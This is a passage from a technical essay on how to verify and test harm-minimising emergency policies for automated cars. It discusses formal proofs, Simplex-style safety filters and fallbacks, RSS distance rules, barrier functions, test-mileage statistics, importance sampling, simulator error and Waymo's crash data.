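The comparison also works with a less accurate crash model. If the model overestimates all harm by 20%, the same manoeuvre still has the lower estimated harm. If both manoeuvres end in hitting the same car from behind, the proof needs no injury curve, since the slower impact is less harmful. But if braking hits the car in front and swerving hits a cyclist, the proof needs an injury curve for each and a judgement about how their injuries compare, and errors no longer cancel. A verifier using the energy formula would certify a policy that hits a pedestrian to avoid a slightly faster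 collision with a car. A proof based on the same harm function as the training reward can't reveal a fault in that function.

A harder problem is that the car's sensors can't detect everything. If the next lane only rarely contains a hidden car, swerving can cause less harm on average than braking. But swerving causes more harm whenever a car is there, so it is false that a policy that swerves never does worse than braking. Requiring that property would rule out swerving here, even though swerving would reduce the average harm.

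The engineer could instead require that the *expected* harm, given the policy's inputs, be no higher than with full braking. The proof then depends on the probability that the next lane is occupied, which someone would have to estimate from traffic data that includes rush hour.

Full braking can also be too low a standard. In the tests of Wang and colleagues, a policy could have caused three times as much harm as their analytic method and still have caused less than full braking. Where a formula that outperforms full braking exists, it is a better reference.

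The strictest standard would require the policy to come close to the minimum possible harm, but this standard also depends most on the crash model. If the model has errors, a good policy might fail verification because it doesn't use a manoeuvre that only works in the simulator.

Some properties can be defined without a harm score. An engineer might try to prove that the car never steers onto a pavement where someone is standing, which would rule out the sacrifice of bystanders that the German ethics commission forbids. A practical approach would probably combine several proofs, for example that the policy prevents avoidable collisions, never hits a vehicle faster than it would have hit that vehicle under full braking, and stays off occupied pavements. Choices between different victims would still be the hardest to cover, because any proof about them relies on a disputed comparison of injuries.

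## Can a simpler system keep the policy within safe limits?

Engineers who can't prove much about a large network can add a simpler system that checks each action the network proposes. If the check rejects an action, a *fallback controller* drives instead. Whatever the engineers prove about the check and the fallback holds for any network, however large. The proof still depends on a model of the car, the road and the other drivers, so Marzari and colleagues conclude that such methods "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden".

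### A network, a check and a fallback

Control engineers call this arrangement the *Simplex architecture*. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it was originally meant to let engineers test new controllers on dangerous machines and update them while the machines were running. The fallback can be less capable than the network, which *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats as fundamental. In a car, the fallback might only be able to brake in its lane.

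Suppose the network proposes holding the car's current speed. The check predicts where the car would be a tenth of a second later and works out whether full braking from there would still avoid a collision. If so, the car holds its speed. Otherwise, the fallback brakes now, while braking can still prevent a collision. A car that starts out able to avoid a collision by braking will therefore always be able to, as long as the predictions are right.

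The check can also adjust an action instead of replacing it. In *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026), the basic filter monitors how much room the car would have left if it started braking now. When this room falls below a threshold, the filter blends the policy's command with braking. The filter's guarantee holds for any policy, but only within the assumed operational design domain, the conditions in which the car is meant to drive.

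Some commercial systems have a similar structure. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a separate onboard layer that verifies the paths its main model generates. NVIDIA describes a production Mercedes-Benz in which a conventional safety system runs alongside a neural network that does the core driving. These are the companies' own accounts, and neither describes a harm-minimising policy. Waymo (2026) calls its layer "AI-based", so it is probably not the small, provable checker used in the Simplex design.

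### Minimum distances

The best-known distance rules for automated cars are *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye. RSS turns common-sense rules, such as not hitting anyone from behind, into formulas. For a car that follows another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

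d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a_acc ρ² + (v_r + a_acc ρ)² / (2 a_min) − v_f² / (2 a_max)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst about both cars. The front car brakes at up to a_max, while the rear car accelerates at up to a_acc until it responds and then brakes at no less than a_min.

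Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, work through a case in which both cars travel at 25 m/s (90 km/h). The response time is 0.5 seconds and a_acc is 0.3g, where g is 9.81 m/s². If the rear car can brake at 0.6g and the front car at 1g, the rear car covers 12.9 metres before it responds and 59.5 metres while it brakes. The front car stops in 31.9 metres, so the minimum distance is 12.9 + 59.5 − 31.9 = 40.5 metres. Other braking limits give very different distances:

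| Rear car's minimum braking | Front car's maximum braking | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6g | 0.6g | 19.3 m |
| 0.6g | 1g | 40.5 m |
| 0.6g | Unlimited | 72.4 m |
| 0.3g | 1g | 100.1 m |
| 0.05g (ice) | 1g | 695.3 m |

If the distance falls below the minimum, the rear car must respond within ρ and then brake at a_min or harder until the distance is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that does this never hits the car in front, provided the front car never brakes harder than a_max or rolls backwards. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies this rule and a second rule for cars approaching head-on.

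The guarantee depends on braking limits that the rear car can't measure directly. If the rear car assumes that the front car can brake at only 0.6g when the true figure is 1g, it follows 21 metres too closely. Friction can also differ between the two cars, for example when the front car brakes on a cleared tyre track and the rear car is on ice just beside it. If the rear car always assumed the worst conditions, it would have to leave a gap of 700 metres even on a dry summer road. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operational design domain into many small sets of conditions, each with its own limits and its own proof. It would still be uncertain whether the car had identified the conditions correctly.

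The formula also assumes correct distances and speeds, so it offers no protection from a vehicle that the sensors miss. And it doesn't stop others from causing a crash. A car surrounded by traffic on a motorway can't guarantee that it will avoid a collision, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim only to ensure that the car never causes one.

Koopman and colleagues also found a gap in the formula when the rear car has better brakes than the front car. Suppose both travel at 25 m/s and the front car brakes at 5 m/s². The rear car holds its speed for half a second, then brakes at 10 m/s². The formula gives a minimum distance of zero, because the rear car would stop first. But we calculate that the rear car gains 1.25 metres before their speeds match, so it would hit the front car if it started any closer than that. The original proof assumes that the front car can brake harder, and Koopman and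 colleagues add a term for when the rear car can.

### Barrier functions on the road

A distance rule like this one demands a fixed minimum of braking once the gap is too short. A *control barrier function* can ask for a small correction earlier. The barrier certificate described above compared a car's stopping distance with its distance d to an obstacle. With the sign reversed, it measures the room to spare:

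h = d − v² / (2a)

The filter requires that h never shrink by more than a fraction λ in one step:

h_next ≥ (1 − λ) h

Among the actions that satisfy this condition, the filter picks the one closest to the policy's proposal. Suppose a car is 40 metres from a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s². It needs 25 metres to stop, so h is 15 metres. With λ at 0.1, h must be at least 13.5 metres after a tenth of a second. If the policy proposes coasting, which would reduce h to 13 metres, the filter brakes at about 2 m/s² instead. With λ at 0.2, the minimum would be 12 metres, so the filter would allow coasting.

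If h is badly chosen, the filter can require harder braking than the car can manage. Suppose an engineer sets h = d. At 20 m/s the car covers 2 metres per step, so with λ at 0.1 the condition permits coasting until the obstacle is 20 metres away. But the car needs 25 metres to stop at that speed, so no action can then satisfy the condition for long.

Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, avoid this by predicting what would happen if every vehicle braked to a stop along its route. They define h as the smallest clearance in that prediction. If this clearance is sufficient now, braking along the route keeps it sufficient, so the filter always has at least one acceptable action.

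The filters were tested on ten driving policies taken from early in training, when they still crashed often. Each filter had 60 one-minute runs, in which 12 to 16 vehicles drove on simulated copies of a real roundabout and a real intersection in Germany.

| Filter | Collisions per km | Switches to the fallback per 1,000 decisions | Vehicles reaching their exit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | – | 0.87 |
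| Five filters that look one step ahead | 0.25 to 1.22 | – | 0.75 to 1.12 |
| Accept the action or brake | 0 | 65.7 | 1.18 |
| Filter of Xu and colleagues | 0 | 3.3 | 1.20 |

Every collision under the one-step filters followed a moment when no available action satisfied the condition. Preventing collisions also let more vehicles reach their exits, so safety did not reduce efficiency here. The last two rows are the closest evidence here on unnecessary interventions. Both of those filters prevented every collision, but one switched to the fallback twenty times as often as the other, so most of its switches were avoidable.

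Xu and colleagues' guarantee assumes that every vehicle cooperates, moves exactly as a simple model predicts, and broadcasts its position, speed and route without delay. The simulated roads also contained no pedestrians or cyclists. These assumptions affected how the vehicles drove. When Xu and colleagues replaced recorded human drivers at the roundabout with filtered policies, the median journey was 14% shorter, mainly because vehicles entered in front of circulating traffic. They entered half the time when the next vehicle was 1.39 seconds away, compared with 3.89 seconds for the human drivers. The filter ignores right of way and lets a vehicle enter if the circulating vehicle can brake in time, which is risky if a human is driving the circulating vehicle.

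The fallback can also fail. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026), a study of adaptive cruise control, found that its emergency fallback could violate the safety limit the filter was meant to enforce.

### Comparing predicted outcomes

A check can also simulate the next few seconds under each option and compare the results. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists what such checks examine before the car acts, including collision risk, the space other road users could reach, the edges of the road, and whether the fallback would still work.

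A single fallback may fail where another would succeed. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) therefore simulates several in parallel, keeps those whose predicted paths stay within the limits, and chooses the one that leaves the policy the most freedom. In five simulation studies, including one with changing friction on a highway, this led to fewer failures than filters with one fallback. Its safety result assumes fallbacks that someone has already certified.

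All these checks classify a predicted path as safe or unsafe. If every path ends in a crash, the check has to compare harm instead, as the hybrid braking method of Wang and colleagues did. Let Ĥ stand for predicted harm. The check accepts the policy's manoeuvre if

Ĥ(policy) ≤ Ĥ(fallback)

With perfect predictions, the policy can never do more harm than the fallback. If each prediction can be wrong by up to ε, the policy's true harm can exceed the fallback's by up to 2ε, because the check may underestimate the policy's harm and overestimate the fallback's. The value of ε has to cover errors about friction, what the sensors detect, how other road users will react and how badly each crash would injure people.

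### Deciding when to take over

Using an emergency policy also requires deciding when to give it control. Emergencies are so rare that most alarms will be false, as with detectors of unfamiliar situations. Suppose a real emergency occurs once per 100,000 miles and a false alarm once per 10,000 miles. Over 100,000 miles, a detector that catches every emergency activates the policy once for a real emergency and ten times for false alarms, so about 10 of every 11 activations are false. If the detector misses half of the emergencies, about 20 of every 21 activations are false.

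One false alarm per 10,000 miles is already a demanding standard. At an average of 30 mph, a detector that decides ten times a second makes 12 million decisions over that distance. For half of its activations to be genuine, it could raise only one false alarm in 120 million decisions, or one every 100,000 miles.

A system whose activations are mostly false may still be acceptable if the false ones do little harm. With ten false activations for each real one, the activations reduce total harm only if a false one causes, on average, less than a tenth of the harm that a real one prevents. A brief touch of the brakes on an empty road probably meets this standard, but a hard swerve in traffic may not.

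Waiting until the warning persists can reduce false alarms, but an emergency leaves little time for that. In the opening emergency, we calculate that waiting another 0.2 seconds would raise the impact speed from about 16 to about 29 km/h.

### When no crash was coming

A policy trained only on emergencies, like that of Merola and colleagues, encounters no false alarms during training. It may learn that a vehicle waiting at a junction is about to pull out, because every such vehicle in its training did.

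For example, suppose the policy can't tell whether a waiting vehicle will pull out. Swerving loses 5 points either way, since it sometimes causes another collision. Carrying on loses 40 points if the vehicle pulls out and nothing if it stays. In training the vehicle always pulls out, so swerving is right. On the road it pulls out in only one activation in eleven, so carrying on loses 3.6 points on average and is the better choice, but the policy still swerves.

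A pure harm function also does not reward normal driving when there is no danger. A straight course and a violent swerve across an empty road both score zero, so smaller reward terms or chance determine which one the policy learns. Hard braking is less extreme but can cause a rear-end collision, a risk Vakili and colleagues noticed in their simulations.

Engineers can include false alarms in the training in realistic proportions and let the policy return control immediately. Returning control also needs a rule. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a module that switches back to the main controller only once the system is safe and stable. A car that has just swerved may be at an angle in the wrong lane, so the emergency policy may have to drive for several seconds after a false alarm.

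### What is left for the learned policy?

A check that guarantees safety might leave almost no use for the learned policy. In the opening emergency, the following car was 10 metres behind the vehicle in front, but the RSS formula required about 11.3 metres, even if the car did not accelerate before responding. A distance rule would have made it brake about a quarter of a second earlier and prevented the emergency. *ScenePilot* (2026) notes that RSS distances are intentionally conservative, so a car that keeps to them would seldom need an emergency policy to respond to the vehicle in front.

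The experiments suggest that this objection is too strong for ordinary driving. After Xu and colleagues trained their policies further with the filter running, the filter changed only 6.1% of the policies' actions, and the policies still determined how quickly the vehicles reached their exits. In *Safe and Efficient CAV Lane Changing using Decentralised Safety Shields* (2025), lane-changing policies with a filter had no crashes in 100 test episodes at either of two traffic levels and drove at speeds close to those of unfiltered policies. The filter in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sharply reduced collisions in simulated traffic while often allowing smaller gaps between vehicles, so it did not work simply by keeping them further apart.

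In an unavoidable crash, a check that accepts only actions with a safe way out rejects every action, so the fallback takes over in exactly the situations the harm-minimising policy was trained for. The check can avoid this by rejecting only actions with worse predicted outcomes than the fallback's, which gives the policy the most freedom where the fallback does badly. For example, if full braking would still lead to a crash at 40 km/h, the policy may choose any manoeuvre with less predicted harm.

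### When both options end in a crash

This weaker check works well if the predictions are accurate, but a difference in road friction alone can reverse the comparison. In the invented case below, braking and swerving both end in a crash, and the car can't tell whether the road ahead is wet.

| | Harm if dry (70% likely) | Harm if wet (30% likely) | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 16 | 24 | 18.4 |
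| Swerve | 5 | 35 | 14.0 |

A check on average harm accepts the swerve, although swerving is worse than braking in 30% of these emergencies. A check that requires the policy never to do worse than the fallback rejects the swerve, which leaves average harm 4.4 points higher. So the engineer has to choose between preventing a worse outcome in each crash and reducing harm across all crashes. The average-harm check also depends on the estimated chance of a wet road. If the true chance is above 50%, swerving does more harm on average, but a check that still uses 30% will accept it.

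The stricter standard can exclude the policy altogether. If each prediction could be wrong by up to 10 points, and the errors are unrelated, the check can guarantee an improvement only when the policy's predicted harm is at least 20 points lower than braking's. Braking has a predicted harm of only 18.4, so even a swerve with a predicted harm of zero would fail.

Errors that shift the predictions for the policy and the fallback equally cancel out when the two are compared. The comparison is therefore more reliable when both brake and differ only in when and how hard. If one brakes and the other swerves, they usually end in different collisions, perhaps with different people, so less of the error cancels out.

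Training can also bias the comparison towards the policy, because it favours manoeuvres whose harm the simulator underestimates. A check that uses the same crash model will accept those manoeuvres. A separately developed crash model would help, as would different sensors. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) makes the similar but more general point that backup systems copied from one design can share its faults.

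The check is therefore more reliable for a policy that only brakes than for one that swerves. But steering probably produced much of the benefit in Porav and Newman's experiments, so a check strict enough to rule out bad swerves would also block many good ones.

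## How much testing would show that the policy is safe enough?

Proofs and backup checks depend on models of the road, so a developer also has to test the policy itself. The rarer a failure is, the more testing it takes to rule it out. If emergencies occur once per 100,000 miles, showing that the policy fails in fewer than 1% of them takes about 30 million miles of driving on the road. A simulator can stage as many emergencies within an hour, but the reliability of the result depends on how accurate the simulator is.

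### How many miles without a failure?

Suppose failures occur at random, at a constant rate of r per mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn). To be confident at level C that the true rate is below r, a tester needs a clean drive so long that a car with rate r would have had at most a 1 − C chance of it. That gives

n = −ln(1 − C) / r

At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3.0, so the distance is three divided by the rate.

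In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to US road deaths. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the required distance is 3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a rate of 1.34 for 2022 and a range of about 1.1 to 1.4 since 2014. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, estimated a rate of 1.20 for 2024, which would require 250 million miles.

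Even a fleet safer than human drivers could easily fail this test. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers has a 5% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. A fleet with half the human death rate has a 22% chance, and one with a tenth of that rate has a 74% chance. The test can continue after one death, but the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that the fleets of the time would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive such distances, so test-driving alone could not establish safety before release. A hundred cars averaging 25 mph day and night would take twelve and a half years to cover 275 million miles. Waymo's fleet is now much larger and added about 50 million driverless miles between March and June 2026. At that pace, 275 million miles would take around 16 months. But a company can run a fleet of that size only after releasing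 the cars.

Minor collisions are more common than deaths, so measuring their rate takes fewer miles. According to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), 6.1 million miles with trained operators were enough to detect moderate to large differences in the rates of low-severity events. But minor collisions could be a misleading stand-in for severe ones when testing a harm-minimising policy. Such a policy is supposed to accept a minor collision to avoid a severe one, so its rate of minor collisions could rise while it saves lives.

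### From miles to emergencies

For a policy that drives only in emergencies, it is natural to measure the failure rate per emergency. With r at 1%, the formula gives 3.0 / 0.01, or about 300 emergencies without a failure. If one emergency occurs every 100,000 miles, meeting that many takes 30 million miles of driving. The emergency rate is an assumption, and it depends heavily on how dangerous a situation has to be to count as an emergency. At one per 20,000 miles, the distance falls to 6 million miles, and at one per million miles, it rises to 300 million.

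A failure rate of 1% may also be too high. It allows one failure per 10 million miles, and if one failure in ten killed somebody, the policy's failures alone would cause one death per 100 million miles, which is close to the whole US death rate of 1.09. Showing that the policy's death rate is below the US rate would take about 2,750 emergencies without a death, which again means 275 million miles of driving. Counting emergencies instead of miles therefore doesn't reduce the driving needed on the road, but it helps because developers can stage emergencies elsewhere.

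The tester also has to define a failure. The standard suggested earlier for proofs also works here, so a failure is an emergency in which the policy does more harm than full braking would have. The tester then has to reconstruct what would have happened under full braking and investigate whether a bad outcome was due to something the car couldn't sense.

Counting failures also ignores how severe they are. To estimate average harm to within 10% at 95% confidence, when its standard deviation is twice the average, a tester needs

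(1.96 × 2 / 0.1)² ≈ 1,540 emergencies

or 154 million miles. If a few very severe crashes dominate the average, the standard deviation is larger and the test takes longer still.

False alarms are easier to study because they are more common. At ten for every real emergency, 30 million miles would include about 3,000 false alarms. If none caused a crash, the tester could be 95% confident that fewer than one in a thousand would.

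### Retraining restarts the count

A test result applies to one set of weights. Retraining changes the weights, and a change that improves average performance may still reverse the choice between braking and swerving in a particular emergency. 30 million clean miles driven before retraining are evidence about the old policy. They are also some evidence about the new policy if it behaves much like the old one. A developer can look for differences by running recorded emergencies through both policies, but the recordings may not include an emergency in which the two differ.

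In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) make this restart part of the training. They trained neural controllers to balance a pole on a cart and to fly a small drone, then tested each controller on randomly drawn scenarios. When a controller violated a safety limit, they added that scenario to the training set, retrained the controller, and drew new scenarios. A controller passes only after a long enough run of new scenarios without a violation. The tester can then say with confidence 1 − δ that the probability of a violation is at most ε, but only for scenarios drawn in the same way.

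Passing the test is weaker evidence of safety if the developer has tested several versions of the policy. A policy that fails in exactly 1% of emergencies has a 5% chance of passing a test that requires no failures in 300 emergencies. If the developer retrains it ten times without improving it and tests every version, there is a 40% chance that at least one version passes. The developer can correct for this by lengthening the test to about 530 emergencies, which reduces each version's chance of passing by luck to 0.5%.

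### Speeding up the tests

In a simulator that copies ordinary traffic, almost all the driving is uneventful and the policy handles it easily. *Importance sampling* makes the dangerous cases more frequent, then gives each failure a smaller weight to compensate.

Suppose the car in front brakes hard in one encounter out of 1,000. The policy fails in 10% of those encounters and in none of the others, so its true failure rate is one in 10,000. Estimating this rate to within 20% at 95% confidence takes about 960,000 ordinary simulations. Now let the simulator make the front car brake hard half the time. Hard braking is then 500 times as common as on the road, so each failure counts as 1/500 = 0.002 of a failure. In 1,000 simulations there are about 500 cases of hard braking and 50 failures, and the estimated rate is

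50 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0001

which is correct. About 1,800 simulations now give the same precision, a speed-up of roughly 500.

The speed-up depends on two assumptions. First, the tester must know how often hard braking occurs. If it occurs twice as often as assumed, in one encounter out of 500, the estimate is half the true rate, however many simulations the tester runs. Second, the tester must have guessed correctly which cases are dangerous. Suppose the policy also fails in one ordinary encounter out of 10,000, perhaps because of a shadow on the road. This doubles the true failure rate but usually wouldn't change the estimate, because 1,800 simulations contain only about 900 ordinary encounters and have less than a 10% chance of including such a failure.

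*Adaptive stress testing* is a form of falsification in which a second learning program controls the disturbances, such as when a pedestrian steps out or how noisy a sensor is. It earns reward for making the policy fail and loses reward for using unlikely disturbances, so it searches for the most plausible way to cause a crash. If a crash needs three independent events, each with a chance of one in 100, random simulation takes a million runs on average to produce it. A search guided by near misses may need far fewer. However, the method does not estimate how often failures would occur, so it has no speed-up comparable with that of importance sampling. How realistic its failures are also depends on the probabilities that the tester assigns to the disturbances.

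Feng and colleagues combined learning with importance sampling in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). They trained the simulated traffic to choose when to make a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in front of the car under test. Ordinary reinforcement learning struggles with this task because nearly every moment of a drive is irrelevant to safety, so they removed those moments from the training data and joined up the critical ones, which is why they call the method *dense*. They then weighted the crashes by how likely the manoeuvres are in real traffic.

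Researchers tested a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks while a computer added virtual traffic around it. This method was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing. If it worked equally well for an emergency policy, 30 million miles of testing would shrink to between 300 and 30,000. But the probabilities it used came from a model of how people drive, fitted to recordings of ordinary traffic, which contain few emergencies.

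### When the simulator is wrong

A simulator error can affect every test run in the same way. Suppose the simulator assumes that a car can brake at 8 m/s², but one road allows only 7. A policy that travels at 20 m/s and starts braking 27 metres from an obstacle stops with 2 metres to spare in the simulator. On the road, it hits the obstacle at about 17 km/h. The policy could pass 300 or 300,000 simulated tests without revealing the problem, since they all share the same braking error. The formula for the number of tests doesn't account for this, because it assumes that the simulated failure rate is the real one.

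Traffic behaviour is harder to check than friction. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator that estimates crash rates in realistic traffic. In about 6,000 test episodes, the planning module of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, crashed 4.16 times per 1,000 miles. The paper compares this with a human rate of 1.86 crashes per million miles, about 2,000 times lower.

The planner received exact information about traffic lights and surrounding objects, so perception errors can't explain its poor result. But the human rate comes from real roads and the planner's rate from a simulator. If simulated drivers cut in more often than real ones, or do less to avoid a collision, some of the gap is due to the simulator. A tester could measure this by putting a model of an ordinary human driver in the planner's place. If the model crashed once every 10,000 miles, about 50 times the real human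 rate, the planner's figure would be much less alarming.

A developer can test a simulator by using it to predict, for example, the impact speeds in a set of track tests before anyone runs them. If the measured speeds match the predictions, that is good evidence that the simulated tyres and brakes are realistic, but it is not evidence about how other drivers behave.

### Tests built around emergencies

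Engineers can test the policy in realistic emergencies by using police reports and measurements to recreate real crashes in a simulator, then putting the policy in the place of one of the drivers. Waymo did this with fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

The 82% result is more relevant to an emergency policy, because a car can avoid initiating a crash by keeping to the speed limit and stopping at red lights, without ever making an emergency manoeuvre. Replacing the responding driver tests whether the car can avoid a crash caused by someone else's mistake. But these tests include only situations in which people crashed, so they can't show whether a policy would swerve for a harmless mailbox. A human driver would have passed the mailbox without incident,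 leaving no crash to reconstruct.

This selection also makes a comparison with the original drivers unfair, since all of them crashed. Waymo therefore compares its system with a model of a driver who is "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict" (NIEON). This attentive driver is a much tougher standard than the average driver, who is sometimes drunk or looking at a phone. Suppose the policy avoids 80 of 100 reconstructed crashes and the attentive driver avoids 70. The policy could have avoided the same 70 crashes and ten more, or it could have avoided 25 that the attentive driver didn't and failed to avoid 15 that the attentive driver did. The tester should therefore examine every crash that only the attentive driver avoided, even though the policy did better overall.

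The comparison depends heavily on the assumed reaction time. At 20 m/s, a driver who reacts 0.3 seconds later travels another 6 metres before braking, enough to turn many near misses into collisions. Waymo also has no crash rate per mile for drivers this attentive, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

Withheld scenario families test whether the policy can handle types of emergency it was not trained on. Someone other than the developer should choose them, because a developer who knows that a test involves a lorry shedding its load will probably add lorries to the training. The number of families matters more than the number of runs. If the policy passes 10,000 runs spread over five families, that gives only five observations about new types of emergency. Even if the families were a random sample of those on the road, the policy could still fail in up to 45% of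 all families, at 95% confidence. Reducing this bound to 5% would require the policy to pass in 59 families. But people choose the families, and they can only choose emergencies they have thought of.

Track tests use a real car and soft dummies that move on cables or low platforms. They can show that the camera recognises a pedestrian in low sun, that the brakes respond as fast as the simulator assumed, and that the car remains stable while it swerves. They can't reproduce how surprised drivers react, and the dummies only follow programmed paths. Each run also takes time to set up. Fifty runs without a failure bound the failure rate at only 6%, and only for the types of emergency tested.

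A policy can also run in the background while another driver controls the car. It receives live images and computes actions, but the car doesn't carry out those actions. This is the best way to measure false activations, because it uses real traffic at no risk to anyone. To show fewer than one false activation per 100,000 miles, a developer would need about 300,000 miles without any.

Silent running can't show what would have happened after the policy's manoeuvre. If the policy chooses to swerve left but the human driver brakes, the next image comes from a car that braked, and from then on the policy is responding to the human's driving. A simulator can work out what would have followed the swerve, but the result again depends on how the simulated traffic reacts.

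### What driverless fleets have recorded

Waymo publishes the largest set of driverless crash data and compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets in the cities where it operates. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made an independent comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body. Their preprint, *Rise of the machines*, covers crashes from 2021 to 2024.

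| Source | Driverless miles | Crashes counted | Change against human drivers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Serious injury or death | −95% | −99% to −85% |
| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Any reported injury | −82% | −85% to −79% |
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million | Reportable to police | −68% | −75% to −60% |
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million | Non-fatal injury | −81% | −89% to −68% |

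Waymo shows its intervals only in charts, so we calculated the first two from its crash counts, treating the human rate as exact. The serious-injury result is based on about 3 Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles for a separate result on deaths. Waymo reports that an earlier peer-reviewed paper by its researchers, covering 56.7 million miles, found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections.

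The average human driver is a low standard. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) describes the objection that the comparison sets Waymo's new cars with expensive sensors against old cars and distracted drivers, so it may mostly show the value of automatic braking. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports an insurance study that partly answers this objection. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the overall driving population and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern driver-assistance systems, though both comparison groups still include distracted and drunk drivers.

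Many Waymo cars carry nobody, so fewer people can be hurt when they crash. In Teoh and colleagues' sample, 31 of the 64 driverless cars in police-reportable crashes were empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports that someone was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes studied and in 66% of comparable human crashes. For occupied driverless cars alone, the figure was 44%, so Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. This gap is in the share of crashes that injure someone, not in how often cars crash. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with an airbag deployment fell by 82%, the same reduction as for injury crashes.

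The choice of human benchmark has a large effect. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most and corrects for injury crashes that people don't report. Teoh and colleagues use the whole urban area and make no such correction, but they exclude Waymo crashes too minor for a reasonable person to report. The resulting reduction is 90% in Waymo's comparison and 76% in Teoh and colleagues'. This illustrates the point in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) that adjusting for mileage does not by itself make a comparison valid.

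The underreporting correction alone matters less. Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported. We calculate that without this correction, Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

Some results are too uncertain to interpret. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate, but this is based on three crashes, and the interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69. In Austin, the overall crash rate was 3% higher than for human drivers, but this is also based on little data because the cars drove few miles. Both studies leave out motorways, and Quartz (2026) reports the criticism that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance.

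Averages can also hide a bad software release, because Waymo pools data from all its releases. Suppose one release drove 5% of the miles and caused serious-injury crashes at the human rate, while every other release caused none. We would expect about three such crashes in total, which is how many Waymo recorded. Waymo explains that splitting the data by release would leave too few crashes for firm conclusions, but a developer needs to know how safe the latest release is before putting it on the road.

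These criticisms cast more doubt on the size of the benefit than on its existence. The company's own data, an independent reading of crash reports, and insurance claims all point to large reductions on the roads where Waymo operates.

### Why those results do not carry over

One company's safety record does not show how safe another company's robotaxis are. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often per mile than Waymo's in San Francisco, though the data covered only about one million miles for Waymo and three quarters of a million for Cruise. Teoh and colleagues also warn that their results may not apply to other companies or new locations.

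The gap is wider for a harm-minimising policy, which has a different network and training, and may have different sensors. It also has to handle emergencies, whereas a robotaxi can achieve a low crash rate by leaving more room and slowing down early, so that it seldom gets into one. The robotaxi's record then provides little evidence about what it does in an emergency. An emergency policy could perform well or badly without much effect on the fleet's overall crash rate.

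Waymo's results by type of crash fit this explanation. Injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, while front-to-rear injury crashes fell by only 48%. Another driver can still hit a careful car from behind. Jang found that in rear-end crashes above a certain severity, the driverless car was struck about eight times as often as it struck another vehicle. A harm-minimising policy might help in some of the crashes where the car is struck, by moving it forward or out of the lane, but a low overall crash rate is no evidence that it would.

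Fleet data can still help to test an emergency policy, because they show which emergencies occur and how often. Developers can use this to set realistic frequencies in a simulator.

### A test programme in stages

A sensible programme starts with tests that can't hurt anyone and moves to the road only when the remaining questions need real traffic. The developer should fix the weights, the definition of a failure and the pass marks before testing starts. The pass marks below are our suggestions, based on the calculations above.

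| Stage | Test | Evidence needed to continue |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Familiar emergencies | 3,000 new random cases in a simulator, plus a search for failures | No failure in the random cases, which bounds the rate at 0.1%; a remedy for every plausible failure found by the search |
| 2. New emergencies | Withheld families, run in two simulators | Less average harm than full braking in every family |
| 3. Reconstructed crashes | The policy replaces the responding driver | Less total injury risk than an attentive driver, and a review of each case in which that driver did better |
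| 4. Test track | 300 runs with dummies on wet and dry surfaces | No failure, and impact speeds close to the simulator's predictions |
| 5. Silent running | 3 million miles beside another driver | No more than 270 false activations |
| 6. Limited release | 3 million miles with braking only | No failure in about 30 emergencies and no crash caused by a false activation |
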